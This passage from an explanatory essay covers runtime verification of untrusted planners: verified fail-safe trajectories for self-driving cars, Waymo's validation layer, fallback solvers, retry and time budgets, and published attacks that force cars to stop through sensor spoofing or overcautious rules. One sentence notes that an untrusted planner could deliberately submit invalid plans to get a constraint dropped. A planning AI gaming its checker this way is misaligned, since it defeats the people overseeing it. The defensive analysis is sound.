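This kind of guarantee depends on what other people do. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls it "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, list assumptions such as a maximum acceleration and no reversing in a lane. If a driver breaks one of them, the software stops assuming it for that driver and predicts a wider range of movements. This helps only if the software can detect the violation early enough. In the BMW tests, the model capped pedestrians' predicted speed at 2 metres per second, which is slower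 than many people jog.

Pek and colleagues also keep the last verified trajectory in a separate, redundant memory. If the computer running the safety software fails, the car can still follow that trajectory to a safe stop.

Other systems for cars use similar designs. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) places a "Supervisor", built to the car industry's strictest safety level, over an uncertified planner, and illustrates the method on a race car.

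### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-known deployed example of a learned planner with a separate check. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model on board the car produces trajectories, and a "separate and rigorous" validation layer verifies them. The company says this validation is possible because its model explicitly represents things like objects and road features.

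The 2025 post doesn't specify which rules the validation layer enforces, how often it rejects a trajectory or what the car does after a rejection. In Waymo's published fallback, the car comes to a safe stop to reach what Waymo (2020) calls a "minimal risk condition". But the 2025 post doesn't explain how the validation layer triggers this fallback, or whether the car always has a verified stopping trajectory ready, as the induction requires.

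It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo derives the smaller models in its cars from a large model that produces both trajectories and signals for validating them. If the check in the car relies on the same learned perception as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian that the perception misses.

Waymo describes its approach as one "where safety is proven, not just promised", but its proof is statistical. The company reports more than 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth of the serious-injury crashes that human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that the service as a whole is safer than human driving, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes or that the layer is sound. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria for deciding whether a new version is ready for the road. These also apply to the version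 as a whole, not to each trajectory.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private and to publish what reflects well on them. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the December post was an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

### Handing over to a classical planner

In robotics, a neural network can quickly propose a path for a robot arm, and a classical motion planner can take over if a collision checker rejects that path. Suppose the network takes one second and succeeds 90% of the time, while the classical planner takes 20 seconds and always succeeds. The average time is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 seconds, and the worst case is 21 seconds.

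Handing every problem the network fails on to a classical planner can also make the system complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A neural planner is rarely complete on its own, but the combined system is complete if the classical planner is.

Falling back on a classical planner requires a time limit on the network, so that the handover always happens. The classical planner also has to start from the original instance. If it kept the neural planner's choice of C as the van's first stop, even a perfect search for the rest of the route would fail.

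Many classical motion planners are complete only in a weaker sense. Rapidly-exploring random trees, a common method, connect randomly sampled positions until they reach the goal. Under mild conditions, the probability of finding a path, if one exists, approaches 1 as the search continues. But the search never proves that no path exists, and Pek and Althoff note that it may not find an existing path in time. They chose a different method for their fail-safe trajectories because a fallback has to be ready by a deadline.

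### When no feasible plan exists

When the retry budget runs out, either the planner has missed a feasible plan or none exists, and repeated failures can't prove that none exists. A conventional solver can settle the question by finding a plan or proving that there isn't one, but it may run out of time before doing either. Established planners have had bugs, so a claim that no plan exists is more reliable when it comes with a certificate that a separate program can check.

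Some solvers can also find a small set of constraints that can't all be met at once. Suppose again that the van has fuel for only 45 minutes. A solver could report that this limit conflicts with B's deadline, because the only route under 45 minutes, C-A-B, reaches B at minute 40. The dispatcher then knows that changing A's or C's deadline won't help, and can either fill the tank or ask B for ten more minutes.

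If the dispatcher isn't available, the wrapper can relax constraints in an order set in advance. Suppose the company allows C's deadline to slip first, then A's and then B's, but never the fuel limit. Dropping C's deadline, or both C's and A's, still leaves no feasible plan. Dropping B's as well makes C-A-B feasible. That plan also meets A's and C's deadlines, so the wrapper can restore those two and release C-A-B with a note that B will be ten minutes late.

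A constraint that the wrapper may relax is not strictly hard, and the release guarantee covers only the others. The company therefore needs to prevent the wrapper from relaxing physical and legal limits, and anyone who receives the plan should be able to see which constraint it breaks.

The wrapper should relax constraints only after a proof that no plan can satisfy them, not whenever the retry budget runs out. With a full tank and three attempts, the van's planner fails 21.6% of the time even though two feasible routes exist. If the wrapper dropped customer B's deadline after each of these failures, B would often get a late delivery only because all three attempts happened to fail. An untrusted planner could also get a rule dropped by deliberately submitting invalid plans.

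Benchmarks often leave out infeasible instances. In *SafeRun*, a language model and a constraint solver produced a valid training plan within five rounds for all 400 pairs of a request and a runner in the benchmark. But *SafeRun* had excluded pairs with no feasible plan, so the test doesn't show what the system would return if a runner asked for something impossible.

### Leaving time for the fallback

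A fallback that finishes late is useless, so the wrapper should stop retrying while there is still time to run it. Suppose a plan is due at time T, one attempt takes at most a minutes including the check, and the fallback takes at most F minutes. The wrapper should start another attempt at time t only if t + a + F ≤ T.

For example, suppose the van leaves at 8:00, each attempt takes up to one minute and the fallback solver takes up to five. The last attempt must then start by 7:54. If the wrapper begins at 7:50, it has time for five attempts, which all fail 7.8% of the time if attempts are independent. Without the solver, it would have time for ten, which would all fail 0.6% of the time. The five extra attempts would succeed on about 92% of the instances where the first five fail, so reserving time for the solver is better if the solver succeeds on more than that.

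The wrapper can avoid this choice by running the solver first, or at the same time on another computer. The planner can then use all ten minutes to look for a better plan. This takes more computation, because the solver runs even on days when the first attempt passes.

These calculations must use upper limits rather than averages. A hosted language model might take ten times as long as usual when demand is high, so the wrapper has to stop waiting after a fixed time and ignore any answer that arrives later.

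The fail-safe driving software is less sensitive to delays because a fallback is always ready. In Pek and Althoff's measurements, it took an average of 20.1 milliseconds to predict where other road users could go and 16.1 milliseconds to plan a fail-safe trajectory. These averages don't prove that the calculation always finishes in time, but if it is late, the car continues with the trajectory it has already verified.

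The check can also take too long, for example when many vehicles are nearby. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious result, then refine it if time remains. The car can use a plan as soon as the coarse check accepts it, and a more precise check may still accept a plan that the coarse one rejected.

### Attacks that force the system to stop

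Someone who can make the checker reject every plan can stop the service without breaking into any computer. Wan and colleagues searched for such attacks on three planning programs from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. They found nine flaws that made the software too cautious. Seven could stop a car permanently, one could leave it driving but unable to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

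A flaw in Apollo made it treat some passable lanes as blocked because of objects outside them. The software kept 0.4 metres clear of every obstacle, even one outside the lane, and used a car width of 2.11 metres. Suppose two cardboard boxes stand opposite each other, just outside a 2.8-metre-wide lane. The software would subtract 0.4 metres on each side, leaving 2 metres, which is too narrow for the car. It would then treat the lane as blocked, although the car could drive between the boxes without leaving its lane.

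Another flaw affected all-way stops, where the first driver to arrive goes first. Apollo's software counted bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane as waiting traffic. In a simulation, two bicycles parked beside the road kept the car waiting forever at an empty junction.

All three programs used hand-written rules, not learned planners. A learned planner wouldn't remove the problem if the checker used the same rules, because the checker would reject its plans for the same reasons.

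Forced stops can also be dangerous. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could trigger emergency braking on a motorway exit or make a car block the road outside a fire station. The induction assumes that a stationary car is safe, which may not be true if an attacker chooses where it stops.

Other attacks deceive the sensors. In tests for *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used a tilted mirror to make a self-driving car's laser scanner detect a vehicle that wasn't there, and the car stopped in the middle of a turn. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that makes another vehicle appear to drift sideways by up to 1.16 metres, so the car abandons an overtaking manoeuvre. The attack in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distorts the map a car builds as it drives. This raised the share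 of scenes in which the planner couldn't reach its goal from 27% to 44%. A solver could correctly prove that no route exists on the false map, even though one exists on the real road.

These attacks are difficult to defend against because relaxing the caution they exploit could make the car less safe. Only one of the nine flaws in the study by Wan and colleagues looked like an ordinary bug, and the other eight came from deliberately cautious settings or rules. The researchers suggest varying the margins with the situation, for example by allowing a smaller gap at low speed, and looking for suspicious arrangements of roadside objects.

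Their search method is also useful for defence. They defined changes that should never affect a driving decision, such as placing a box well off the road, and then used a program to search for cases where one did. Engineers can run a similar test on any checker to search systematically for false rejects. Checking one type of sensor against another can help against phantom objects, though an attacker may be able to deceive both.

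A rival could attack a delivery service in a similar way by placing a fake order for customer D at −25, due by minute 30. The van can reach D in 25 minutes, so the order looks reasonable, but no route reaches both B and D by minute 30. The checker would then reject every plan, and no real customer would get a delivery. A solver can identify the conflict between B and D, and a declared rule that drops unconfirmed orders first would let the van serve A, B and C.

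Recording where and when each fallback happens also helps operators spot attacks. An attacker who wants to keep a service stopped usually has to repeat the attack, so a sudden cluster of fallbacks at one junction, or after orders from one new customer, is a reason to investigate.
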